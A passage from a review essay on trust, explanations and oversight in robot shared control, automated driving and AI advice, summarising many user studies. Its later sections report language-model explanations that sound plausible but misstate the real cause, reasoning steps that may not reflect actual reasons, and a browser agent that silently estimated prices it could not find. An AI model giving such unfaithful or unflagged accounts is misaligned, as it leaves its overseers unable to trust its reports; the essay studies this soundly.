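Misreading the arm's movement can also affect what the robot does next. If the arm is wrongly heading for the bottle and the user thinks it is taking a detour, he relaxes his hold on the joystick and waits. This gives the software little evidence that he doesn't want the bottle, so the arm keeps going there, and he has trusted it too much. If the arm is taking a detour to the glass and he thinks it has inferred the wrong goal, he pushes left, towards the glass. He will probably trust the arm less afterwards, although it had the right goal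 and a good reason to go around. In the experiments on advice, an explanation could only change what people did with the machine's recommendation, but in shared control it can also change how well the machine performs, because the software infers the goal from the user's reactions.

Displays differ in how many of these causes they can tell apart:

| Why the arm swings right | Display of the inferred goal | Display of the goal and the planned path |
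|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Highlights the bottle | Shows a path to the bottle |
| Detour around a glass | Highlights the cup | Shows a path that bends right and returns to the cup |
| Motor fault | Highlights the cup | Shows a path to the left, which the arm fails to follow |

Highlighting the robot's inferred goal lets the user see when that inference is wrong, but not whether an unexpected movement is a detour or a fault. Showing the path can help the user tell all three apart, provided the software's information is correct. If a faulty camera detects a glass that isn't there, the path will bend around empty space, and the user will notice only with a good view of the table.

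### Showing the goal and the path

Even without a display, a robot can reveal its goal through legible motion, which Dragan, Srinivasa and Kenton Lee distinguished from predictable motion in 2013. Designers have less freedom to use motion as a signal in shared control, because the arm follows a blend of the user's and the robot's commands. The user's input can reduce a wide swing that would have made the goal obvious.

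Brooks and Szafir used pictures instead. They wanted to know why people often hesitate to use shared control even though it makes them more efficient, and suspected that users misread detours. For example, when a joint reaches its limit, a robot arm may have to move away from an object for a moment, and the user then doubts that the software has the right goal.

The 27 participants picked up four objects with a robot while wearing augmented-reality headsets, which draw images over the real scene. One group saw no information about the robot. Another saw a sphere around an object whenever the software gave it a probability above 50%. A third group saw the sphere and also translucent images of the gripper at points along the planned path. Everyone began with the joystick alone and then used the three levels of α in random order.

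| Display | Share of the movement without user input | Predictability rating (1 to 5) | Usability score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.2 | 63 |
| Goal | 39% | 2.3 | 65 |
| Goal and path | 58% | 3.2 | 77 |

People who saw both the goal and the path let go of the controls significantly more than people with no display, and rated the robot significantly more predictable. Seeing only the goal made no significant difference to either measure, and usability did not differ significantly among the groups. The predictability rating included the statement "I understood why the robot moved the way it did", so it partly measured whether participants felt they understood the robot.

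The sphere helped surprisingly little, given that it showed people directly whether the software had the right object, but it did not show why the robot took a detour. The robot followed grasps that an expert had demonstrated, each with two or three points along the way, so it may often have taken a route that looked odd even when the goal was correct. The groups were also small, and everyone who saw the path also saw the goal, so the experiment can't show whether the path alone would have been enough.

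Participants who let go of the controls were relying on the robot, and they had some reason to, because its assistance reduced the number of commands they needed. They needed about 89 per grasp with the joystick alone, 65 when α was 0.5 and 44 when it was 0.99. But the share of time without input doesn't show whether they let go at the right moments, since someone who watched the arm continue towards the wrong object would also have counted as accepting assistance.

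Mark Zolotas and Yiannis Demiris developed an augmented-reality display for a wheelchair that shares control with its user. With Joshua Elsdon, they first described a headset that showed the information the controller used for planning. Brooks and Szafir report that in a later evaluation, people drove better with these explanations than without them. The wheelchair's software handled tasks such as avoiding collisions and did not infer where the user wanted to go. A user who knows this can rule out a wrong guess about the destination as the cause of an unexpected turn, so the turn is easier to interpret than the arm's swing.

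### Signals for a user who is looking elsewhere

Because displays only help people who are looking at them, Mullen and colleagues had participants steer a robotic arm while playing a game on a screen at right angles to it, so that nobody could watch both. In one condition, a headset showed the possible paths, each of which turned from grey to orange as its goal became more likely and faded as the goal became less likely. In another, a wristband squeezed and vibrated when the robot needed guidance. Vibration at the top and bottom, for example, meant that a push up or down would give the robot the most information about the goal. Participants also tried the headset and wristband together, and an ordinary screen that showed the probabilities and text alerts.

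Only ten people took part, but each used all four versions. They spent less time steering with the headset and wristband together than with any other version. They also scored higher in the game whenever they wore the wristband. The headset alone did not significantly reduce steering time compared with the ordinary screen. Some participants found the headset uncomfortable, which may have affected this result.

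The combination also led to the highest "teaching efficiency", the final probability the robot assigned to the right goal divided by the time the participant spent steering. This result adds less than it seems to, because the measure rises whenever people steer for less time and the robot still identifies the right goal.

Mullen and colleagues did not measure trust, but a participant who turns back to a game is relying on the robot to signal when it needs help. The robot signals through a wristband when its planned action would be much worse than the best action for each likely goal, weighted by the goals' probabilities. With one goal a step to the left and the other a step to the right, their measure equals 4p(1 − p), where p is the robot's estimate of the probability that the user wants the bottle. The measure is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.36 when p is 0.9, and 0 when the robot assigns a probability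 of 1 to either goal. If the robot assigns that probability to the wrong object, it never signals, and a user who has learned to wait for the wristband will not be watching. The four tasks included an unfamiliar obstacle and a robot that lost the goal halfway, but in both of these the robot's uncertainty was high enough for the wristband to alert the user.

Other researchers have used touch to show how strongly the robot is steering. Zhang, Tron and Khurshid found in 2021 that haptic feedback improved agreement between person and robot. According to *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, the feedback signalled the robot's level of autonomy. The user then has a rough idea of α but still doesn't know where the robot is trying to go. Haptic feedback is useful for immediate corrections because it triggers quick reflexes, according to *Multimodal Shared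 Autonomy for Social Navigation Assistance of Telepresence Robots* (2022), which also cites an industrial study in which combining haptic feedback with a visualization improved performance.

*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a more recent system that conveys the robot's intent through a guidance field, with either a joystick or a haptic controller. Coordination was smoother with this guidance than with ordinary shared control. The questionnaire had separate questions about whether participants perceived the robot's cues, understood them and adjusted their steering because of them. Separating these steps is useful because a cue can fail at any of them.

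A signal could also identify faults directly. In *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation*, Huang, Aseeri and colleagues (2026) sort the robot's states into "Confirmations" and "Exceptions" and give them distinct patterns on wristbands. They tested this on remote control without blending. In shared control, the user could learn from an exception pattern that the arm had swung right because of a fault.

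### Comparing pictures and speech

Most of these studies changed several things at once or tested one kind of signal. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) kept the robot's controller fixed and changed only what people saw or heard. Their 25 participants, recruited on a university campus, steered a robot arm with a game controller while a vision system inferred which object they wanted.

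Every participant completed two tasks under six conditions. In the shelving task, they put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the sorting task, they picked three items from a cluttered group of six and put each in the correct recycling bin. The last two columns show which condition participants preferred after each task.

| Condition | Information about the robot's inference | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
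|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick without assistance | None | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | None | 8% | 4% |
| Sparse visual | Box around the inferred goal | 24% | 48% |
| Rich visual | Boxes, labels and confidence scores for all candidates | 52% | 16% |
| Sparse auditory | Spoken name of the goal when it changed | 12% | 16% |
| Rich auditory | Spoken names and confidence of candidates above 40% | 0% | 8% |

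All four kinds of feedback improved agreement, the share of the time that the inferred goal matched the participant's assigned goal. They also reduced how often the inferred goal changed. The four did not differ significantly on either measure, so showing the goal's name or a box around it seems to have been enough.

Belsare and colleagues use "corrective inputs" to mean changes in the goal the software inferred, not pushes on the joystick. They reason that the controller and the scene stayed the same, so any difference in the count must have come from how people steered. That is fair, although the count would also be low if the robot stuck with the wrong object throughout. Agreement improved, however, which makes that explanation unlikely.

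Trust followed a less consistent pattern. In the sorting task, the average trust rating on a seven-point scale rose from 4.56 without feedback to 5.52 with the sparse visual display. This was the only increase in either task that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At the end of the study, participants said they trusted the robot more and understood its plan better with visual feedback than with speech.

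Belsare and colleagues conclude that the effect of feedback on trust depends on the task. The evidence is thin, because trust also rose with the same sparse display in the shelving task, from 4.40 to 5.28. That 0.88-point increase was not significant, but it was nearly as large as the 0.96-point increase in the sorting task. Preferences differed more clearly between the tasks, with about half the participants liking the rich visual display best for the simple shelving task but only 16% for the cluttered sorting task. One participant said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

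Another problem with speech was that people couldn't ignore it until they needed it. When the inferred goal kept changing, the announcements kept changing too, and some participants found the longer ones distracting. A few still preferred short announcements because these let them keep their eyes on the objects.

The study measured how much people said they trusted the robot, not whether that trust was calibrated. Some increase in trust was probably justified, because people who could see the inferred goal steered in a way that helped the software get it right, so the robot performed better with the same controller. Participants rated their trust only after each condition, so the study can't show whether trust fell while the robot had the wrong goal.

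Belsare's participants benefited from seeing only the robot's goal, whereas Brooks and Szafir's did not, perhaps because the two studies measured different things. A user who sees that the robot has picked the bottle can correct it immediately, which improves agreement. Letting go of the controls requires more confidence, so the user may also need to know which way the arm will move. A useful next study would test both displays on the same people and include some detours and real faults.

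### When the robot gets worse during the task

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that drops in a remotely driven robot's reliability affected people's trust and how often and when they switched between autonomy modes. Because participants switched between modes, these experiments also involve traded control. In a regression analysis, trust was more strongly tied to participants' own actions than to the robot's performance.

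*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) measured trust while people were driving, partly because answers to a questionnaire after a run can give too much weight to its beginning or end.

The robot's reliability dropped at different points in the run. Early drops affected real-time trust differently from drops in the middle or near the end, according to *Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by Yanco, one of the researchers. This fits the theory that a new operator has little good experience to offset a failure. A test in which the robot always fails at the same point may therefore not predict how failures at other points affect trust.

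The researchers also tested feedback about the robot's confidence. It made no difference to trust, but people chose better between controlling the robot themselves and letting it drive. They also had a higher workload and switched modes more often. Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. That would reduce the workload, but operators would then assume that all was well whenever they received no feedback, even when the robot had failed to detect its own fault.

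Unlike the slides, a summary of the wider project on the grants website Grantome reports that status feedback can improve trust, though again with more workload. The two statements may refer to different experiments, since the project included several. The summary also reports that people trusted the robot more when the researchers reduced their situation awareness. One plausible reason is that operators who see less of what the robot is doing also see fewer of its mistakes, in which case high trust may be a sign that an interface hides too much.

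### Whom people blame

People's trust in a robot after a failure depends partly on whether they think the robot caused it. Kim and Hinds (2006) studied this question in *Who Should I Blame?*, after an observational study of a hospital delivery robot. Their experiment varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave a more autonomous robot more of the credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained itself, they blamed the other participants less but did not blame the robot any less.

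Furlough, Stokes and Gillan later found, similarly, that people usually blamed a robot for errors when told that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it, according to an account from NC State University.

Blame is harder to assign in shared control because the user and the software produce the movement together. If the arm stands still because their commands cancel out, the user may think he is using the joystick badly. He then keeps his trust in the software, which has the wrong goal, and loses confidence in his own steering. By Lee and See's account, both would make him more likely to rely on the software next time. He can just as easily make the opposite mistake, steering into the cup himself and blaming the software because he has seen it override him before.

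Showing each party's contribution could correct either mistake, but people may accept an explanation that wrongly clears the robot, such as a message attributing every collision to the user's input. Kim and Hinds's result does not suggest that a robot can easily escape blame by explaining its actions, though they tested only one form of explanation.

### How often these studies measure trust

Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024, taken from two robotics journals and a major conference. The most common evaluation tool was the NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire. Other common measures were tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time. Neither trust nor situation awareness is on this list, and the review gives no count of the papers that measured either. Some papers did. For example, one studied situation awareness in people who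 polished a surface with a robot, and a few systems used estimates of the operator's trust to adjust the robot's autonomy.

Many of the papers had too few participants to provide much evidence about trust. In 41 of them, fewer than two people took part, usually because the researchers ran no user study or gave only an informal demonstration. Among the studies with more than two participants, the median was 10. If ten people each try two versions of a display, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation and will usually miss a difference half that size. An explanation could therefore have a worthwhile effect on trust without producing a significant result in a typical study.

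Most of the experiments also lasted less than an hour, while people who eat with a robotic arm may use it every day for years. They may learn to interpret movements that puzzled them at first, or stop reading the display. Hagenow and colleagues suggest that users may also change what they do to suit the robot, for example by drinking more coffee if it makes coffee well and tea badly.

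## Experiments on telling drivers what the car is doing and why

Someone using a robotic arm at a dinner table can usually stop and think when it does something unexpected, but a driver often can't. If a driver needs three seconds to work out why the car has done something, a car moving at a steady 100 km/h travels more than 80 metres in that time. Mistakes are also more dangerous in a car, although most experiments use simulators, where participants know that a crash won't hurt them.

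Drivers and cars also mostly trade control instead of sharing it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At Level 3 the driver may look away until the car requests a takeover. At Level 4 the driver doesn't need to take over within the conditions the car was designed for. In *Highly automated driving*, a simulator study of a Level 3 car, drivers could read a text on a side screen until they received a request, and then had eight seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. A driver given an explanation in those seconds has to divide her attention between it and the road.

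### How the car acts and why it acts

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 students drive a simulated 12-kilometre course. The students drove themselves, but the car braked automatically when it was about to hit something, such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second beforehand, a voice gave one group a "how" message ("Car is braking") and another a "why" message ("Obstacle ahead"). A third group heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

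Students who heard a reason, with or without the "how" message, gave the car higher total ratings for being intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable, averaging 24.3 against 21.4 for the other students. Koo and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, although a car can seem dominant without seeming trustworthy.

The students' feelings followed a different pattern. Those who heard both messages felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated, and those who heard only the reason felt best. The paper describes higher scores as better feelings but gives the unhappiest group the higher average (15.6 against 11.8), probably because the researchers reported the scores without reversing them. The test statistic also corresponds to a p-value of about .02, not the reported "p < 0.001".

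Of six measures of safe driving, only the number of times the car ran over the edge of the road differed significantly. This happened 2.8 times on average to students who heard only that the car was braking, and 1.1 times to those who also heard why. The students who heard both messages drove most safely, although that combination annoyed people most. Hearing only the reason, which people liked best, made no difference compared with hearing no message.

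Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which the car had not taken over. They also think that the combined message was too much to process in a hurry. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment didn't measure either. The safety result is also fairly fragile, because its p-value was about .01 and a strict correction for testing six measures would raise it to about .07.

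The car in this experiment always braked for a real obstacle, so drivers were right to let it brake. The results therefore can't show whether giving drivers a reason helps them notice when the car is wrong, for example when they hear "Obstacle ahead" on an empty road.

### Before the action or after it

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations given at different times in a simulated Level 4 car. Each of the 32 participants took four short drives, and on every drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as slowing down for an oversized vehicle. On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, a voice explained each action seven seconds before it happened, and on a third, within a second afterwards. On the remaining drive, the voice gave the reason in advance and then asked for permission to act.

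Participants gave the car significantly higher trust ratings with advance explanations than on any other drive. Du and colleagues also averaged the ratings for advance and late explanations, and this average was not significantly higher than the ratings without explanations. Both results fit the earlier studies they reviewed, in which explanations before an action had generally improved trust or acceptance. An explanation after a takeover request had made drivers feel that they understood the system better, but had not significantly increased their trust.

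Asking the driver's permission did not raise trust ratings, and participants thought the car less intelligent when it asked than when it simply explained what it was about to do. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, they put the drive with permission requests about level with the one that had advance explanations. The questionnaire covered qualities such as competence and reliability, and Du and colleagues suspect that participants considered something else when they ranked the drives. Being able to refuse the car's request may have been one of the things they considered.

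Each drive seems to have had its own set of events, so some of the difference in trust may be due to the events rather than to when the explanations came. In the drive with advance explanations, the car met an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car. In the drive with late explanations, it met a truck that had stopped abruptly, which could alarm passengers however well a voice explained it afterwards.

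Advance explanations also require the car to have planned the action before announcing it. At 100 km/h, it travels nearly 200 metres in seven seconds. It can announce a change of route seven seconds ahead, but not an emergency stop for a child who has just run into the road. The explanations that increased trust the most may therefore be unavailable in the situations drivers find most surprising.

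### Wrong explanations of good driving

The messages in these experiments were true, but *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) also tested false ones. Its 232 participants watched short videos of a simulated self-driving car handling nine scenes correctly, each in three versions that differed only in the explanation. In one scene, the car braked for a pedestrian. One version gave the accurate explanation, another gave the wrong reason (braking for a cyclist), and the third got both the action and the reason wrong (merging right because of a cyclist).

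| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | Would rely on it instead of taking control | Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.6 | 37% | 5.2 |
| Wrong reason | 3.5 | 24% | 3.7 |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.7 | 16% | 2.8 |

When the car's explanations were wrong, people lost confidence in its driving, although the driving was identical. They lost more when doing what the explanation described would have caused a crash. Kaufman and colleagues call the loss of confidence surprising, but it can be sensible. If an explanation misidentifies a pedestrian as a cyclist, the car may have a faulty camera, and its next mistake could matter more. That inference is wrong if separate software writes the explanations and the car drives on correct information. Passengers can't tell which is the case, so a bad explanation can make them distrust a car that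 is driving well.

The setting also affected people's willingness to rely on the car. When the analysis separated danger from difficulty, people were less willing in scenes they considered dangerous but more willing in scenes they considered difficult to drive. This resembles Dzindolet's idea that people compare the machine with themselves, since a difficult manoeuvre gives them a reason to doubt their own skill.

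The effect would probably be smaller in real cars, because two thirds of the experiment's explanations were wrong and participants could compare accurate and inaccurate versions of the same scene. The experiment also had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

Participants could also check each explanation against the video, whereas a driver who is reading can't see whether the car has braked for a pedestrian or a cyclist. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. Wrong explanations can therefore make people distrust the system if they notice the error and trust it too much if they don't.

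### Trust after a malfunction

In 2019 Johannes Kraus and colleagues at Ulm University studied how trust changes during a drive in which the car malfunctions. In their first simulator study, 31 people rode in a Level 3 car on a motorway and played Tetris while it drove. After each automated overtaking manoeuvre, the simulation paused and they rated their trust on a shortened version of Jian's questionnaire.

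Trust rose gradually while everything went well. It dipped when the car asked people to take over, but then it recovered. For about half the participants, the car also malfunctioned, signalled the problem and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, but returned to 5.7 after the next successful manoeuvre. A second takeover request near the end lowered trust in both groups, and it had not recovered by the last measurement.

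The second study, with 47 people, tested whether information given beforehand could prevent the loss of trust. Two of the four groups learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the sensors. They also learned how the car would stop safely and experienced a malfunction during practice. The other two groups knew only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

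| Group | Trust before the malfunction | Just after | At the next rating | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not informed, malfunction | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Informed, malfunction | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |
| Not informed, no malfunction | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 | 6.22 |
| Informed, no malfunction | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.98 |

(For the groups without a malfunction, the columns show ratings at the same points in the drive.)

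After the malfunction, trust fell significantly and then recovered significantly in the uninformed group, but neither change was significant in the informed group. Learning about possible faults also did not significantly lower trust at the start. But the groups had only 11 to 13 people, and the researchers tested each group's dip separately instead of comparing the two. The informed groups had also practised with a malfunction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the practice.

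Kraus and colleagues see this as helping drivers calibrate their trust, because informed drivers knew what to expect and were not surprised by the malfunction. They are partly right, since someone who already knows that the car sometimes fails has little reason to change her opinion after seeing it fail once.

But as with Dzindolet's detector, the explanation didn't include how often the car failed. After a malfunction, drivers might keep as much trust in a car that fails once in ten manoeuvres as in one that fails once in ten thousand. In Kraus's study, both groups that experienced the malfunction ended the drive with more trust than they had just before it, although nobody had repaired the car.

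A better test of calibration would check whether the informed drivers' trust falls at the right moments. Drivers who understood the explanation should look up from their game when a white truck appears ahead. The malfunction also posed unusually little danger, since the car detected it and stopped by itself. Drivers who learn to expect this may be badly prepared for a fault that the car doesn't detect.

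### Drivers who saw the obstacle and did not act

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, created this harder situation on a test track. Their 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation. Each supervised a real car that very reliably steered and kept its distance behind another car at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either a balloon shaped like a car or a full garbage bag, about three seconds before the participant's car would reach it.

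In the first of three experiments, the car braked by itself. In the other two, it did not react to the object, and the 76 drivers had to steer or brake. The researchers had told all of them to supervise the car and intervene when necessary. Some had read detailed instructions, while others had, about a week earlier, attended a class on the car's limits and the situations to watch for. Drivers also received warnings if they looked away too much, and some had to keep their hands on the wheel.

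The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it.

At 70 km/h the car covers about 58 metres in three seconds, and hard braking on a dry road takes about 24 metres. If an object is three seconds ahead, the driver therefore has less than two seconds to start braking if she wants to stop in time. If she waits that long to see whether the car will brake, she can only try to steer around the object.

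Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers did not understand that they needed to act. The drivers had perceived the object (level 1 of situation awareness) but wrongly projected that the car would deal with it (level 3). Half an hour of faultless driving by the car had probably persuaded them more than the instructions had. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, describe a similar pattern in people who read the manual for adaptive cruise control and then used it for two months. Their understanding of the system no longer included the limits they had never met on the road.

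The crashes are strong evidence that telling drivers about a system's limits and making sure they watch the road is not enough. The information may still have prevented some crashes. In the only experiment with minimal instructions, the car braked by itself, so nobody knows how many uninstructed drivers would have crashed. The researchers also didn't test a display of what the car had detected. Such a display might have shown an empty lane where the driver could see a bag, but the driver would have had to notice the difference and act within two seconds.

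Practice may be more useful than further instructions. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers should measure a driver's experience by the range of situations she has met rather than the distance she has driven. On this view, she could learn more from one safe demonstration in which the car fails to brake than from many kilometres of uneventful motorway. Victor and colleagues recommend changing the car itself so that its automation either does not depend on the driver at all or makes it unmistakable that she has to lead and share control.

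### Feeling the car's intent through the wheel

Haptic shared control is the most literal way to follow the second recommendation, because the driver keeps steering. The software calculates the steering angle it would choose, and a motor pulls the wheel towards it. In a simple version, the pull is

T = K(θ_c − θ)

where θ_c is the car's preferred angle, θ is the wheel's actual angle, and K sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose the car would steer 10 degrees to the left and the driver holds the wheel straight. If K is 0.2 newton-metres per degree, she feels a pull of 2 newton-metres, about the same as a one-kilogram weight hanging from the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. If K is 1, it feels like five kilograms, and she has to fight the car to go straight.

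A driver can feel from the pull of the steering wheel which way the car would steer, but not why, since the car can pull the same way when it avoids a pothole and when it misreads an old lane marking. In Koo's terms, this is a "how" message without a "why". Koo's drivers did worst with such a message, but they heard it as speech and could leave the braking to the car. Drivers have to respond to a force on the wheel while they are steering, so it may not make them passive in the same way.

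Keeping drivers' hands involved also preserves the way their gaze guides their steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that this link breaks down when the car steers. It cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people looked further ahead while the car steered automatically but drove less steadily after they took over.

De Winter and colleagues turned years of classroom debates into a written argument with each other about haptic shared control. One defends haptic shared control as a remedy for familiar problems of automation, such as lost awareness and fading skills. Another replies that traded control is a more promising way to make roads safer.

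The argument for shared control is that the driver stays involved throughout, which also keeps her in practice. She notices as soon as she and the car disagree and can make a small correction, rather than having to take over suddenly after half an hour of watching. If the guidance is weak enough, she can override the car's mistakes without finding a button or working out which mode the car is in.

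One objection to shared control is that it saves the driver little work, since she has to steer all the time and can't rest or read. She may also find the constant tugging irritating and switch the guidance off. If she learns to lean on it instead, overtrust returns in a less obvious form. Where the automation steers better than she does, keeping her involved preserves her skills but also lets her keep making mistakes.

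Critics of haptic shared control can cite Victor's finding that some drivers crashed although they had to hold the wheel, so touching it doesn't guarantee that a driver understands what is happening. Supporters can answer that the car was turning the wheel for those drivers, whereas haptic shared control needs them to steer. That answer works only if the guidance is weak. When K is high, the guidance is strong enough that a driver can relax her arms and let the wheel turn by itself, which makes her a supervisor again.

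De Winter and colleagues conclude, as a compromise, that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones. This makes sense on an empty motorway, where the automation rarely needs help and steering is tedious. But trading control in simple surroundings is safe only if the car can handle a sudden hazard itself, or recognises it early enough for the driver to take over. The drivers in Victor's study were also on a quiet road, behind a single car, until an object appeared three seconds ahead.

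## Experiments with explanations written by AI systems

Haptic guidance comes from the same calculation as the software's steering, but it doesn't show the driver why the software would turn the wheel. A language model can give the driver a reason in a full sentence, but it may generate that sentence separately from whatever steers the car, so the explanation can sound sensible and still be wrong about the cause of the steering.

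### Faithful and plausible explanations

Many displays show part of a controller's state. For example, if a robotic arm's software estimates a 90% probability that the user wants the bottle, a light on the bottle can show that estimate. The estimate may be inaccurate, but it is the same one that guides the arm's movement.

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To explain the arm's movement, it might receive a log of the robot's readings and the user's question, "Why did you go right?" The model can put the goal probabilities into words if the log contains them, but even without them it can produce a reason that such a robot might well have had.

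An explanation is faithful if it gives the real cause of an action, and plausible if it convinces the person who hears it. Suppose the arm swings right because the software has wrongly inferred that the user wants the bottle, and there happens to be a glass on the left. "I moved right to avoid the glass" is plausible, since the user can see the glass, but it is unfaithful because the arm would have swung right anyway. Believing this explanation, he relaxes his hold and waits for the arm to come back to the cup he wants, but it picks up the bottle. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible, such as a string of sensor values that means nothing to him.

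Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing only the supposed cause. If a robot arm is said to swing right because of a glass, but still swings right after they remove it, the glass was not the reason. The same question arises for language models that write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, cite work by Turpin showing that these steps may not represent the actual reasons for the answer. These tests measure the explanation, not the operator's trust, reliance or ability to detect errors. Operators would struggle to run such tests themselves because they see each event only once, with the supposed cause present.

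### Explanations that made people accept more advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law school admission questions. Most got advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were (84% on the reviews and 65% on the law school questions). Everyone who got advice also saw how confident the AI was, and some saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a sentence or two of argument.

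On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's advice and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted words that supported its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over advice and confidence alone on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, so people learned to be careful.

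The arguments accompanying the law school questions come closest to explanations from a language model. A program chose the answers, but a researcher wrote the arguments, including one for each wrong answer, partly from a test preparation book. They were good arguments for whatever the program had picked, but they could not be faithful, because the researcher had no part in the program's choices.

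*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern with natural-language explanations. The explanations raised "appropriate reliance", which counts both following correct advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from people accepting more of the correct advice. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which people must tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, the explanations did not clearly help.

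### Thinking first and checking cheaply

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to make people engage with explanations instead of just reading them. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave reasons for its suggested replacements, such as the carbohydrates saved.

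With the simple designs, people saw all this immediately. The other designs used "cognitive forcing functions", steps meant to make people think before they accept an answer. Participants had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the advice.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
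|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Simple explanations | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without an AI. Their overall score hardly changed, because lower accuracy when the AI was right offset most of the benefit. The averages imply that in those cases people chose correctly about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing, compared with 72% with simple explanations. Trust ratings did not differ significantly (3.7 and 3.9 out of 5), although people who trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A 30-second wait would also not help someone whose robotic arm is already moving.

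Another approach is to make mistakes easier to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) asked people which of four exits a maze led to. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and for half of the 340 people in the first study it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

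The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but not clearly in the smaller ones. People could solve the easy mazes themselves, so the path saved them little work. In a second study, 170 more people got the path in words ("left, up, right"), and this was no better than no explanation. Tracing the words through the maze took about as much effort as solving it.

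A path through a maze is also easier to check than highlighted words in a beer review, because a bad path visibly breaks a rule. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, even if the path doesn't reflect how the software found it.

### People who supervise software agents

A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a multi-step task such as writing code or buying tickets. This is a form of supervisory control, because the person in charge reads the agent's plans and summaries and sometimes approves an action. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers set limits beforehand, planned together with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. Some also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct.

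In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) show how badly this shortcut can work. In their study, 36 people completed two rounds of three programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects in the first round and, after seeing how their solutions had actually performed, 18 of 35 in the second. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

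Other tasks had defects that made the checks fail. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after one of these visible failures, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and come from different tasks, but they suggest that a failure makes people careful only briefly. The study measured error detection and confidence rather than trust, and it varied the defects rather than the agent's explanations.

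In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) varied what people could read about the work of an agent that used a web browser and logged its plan, its actions and the reasons for them. In the first of three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, participants asked the agent what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

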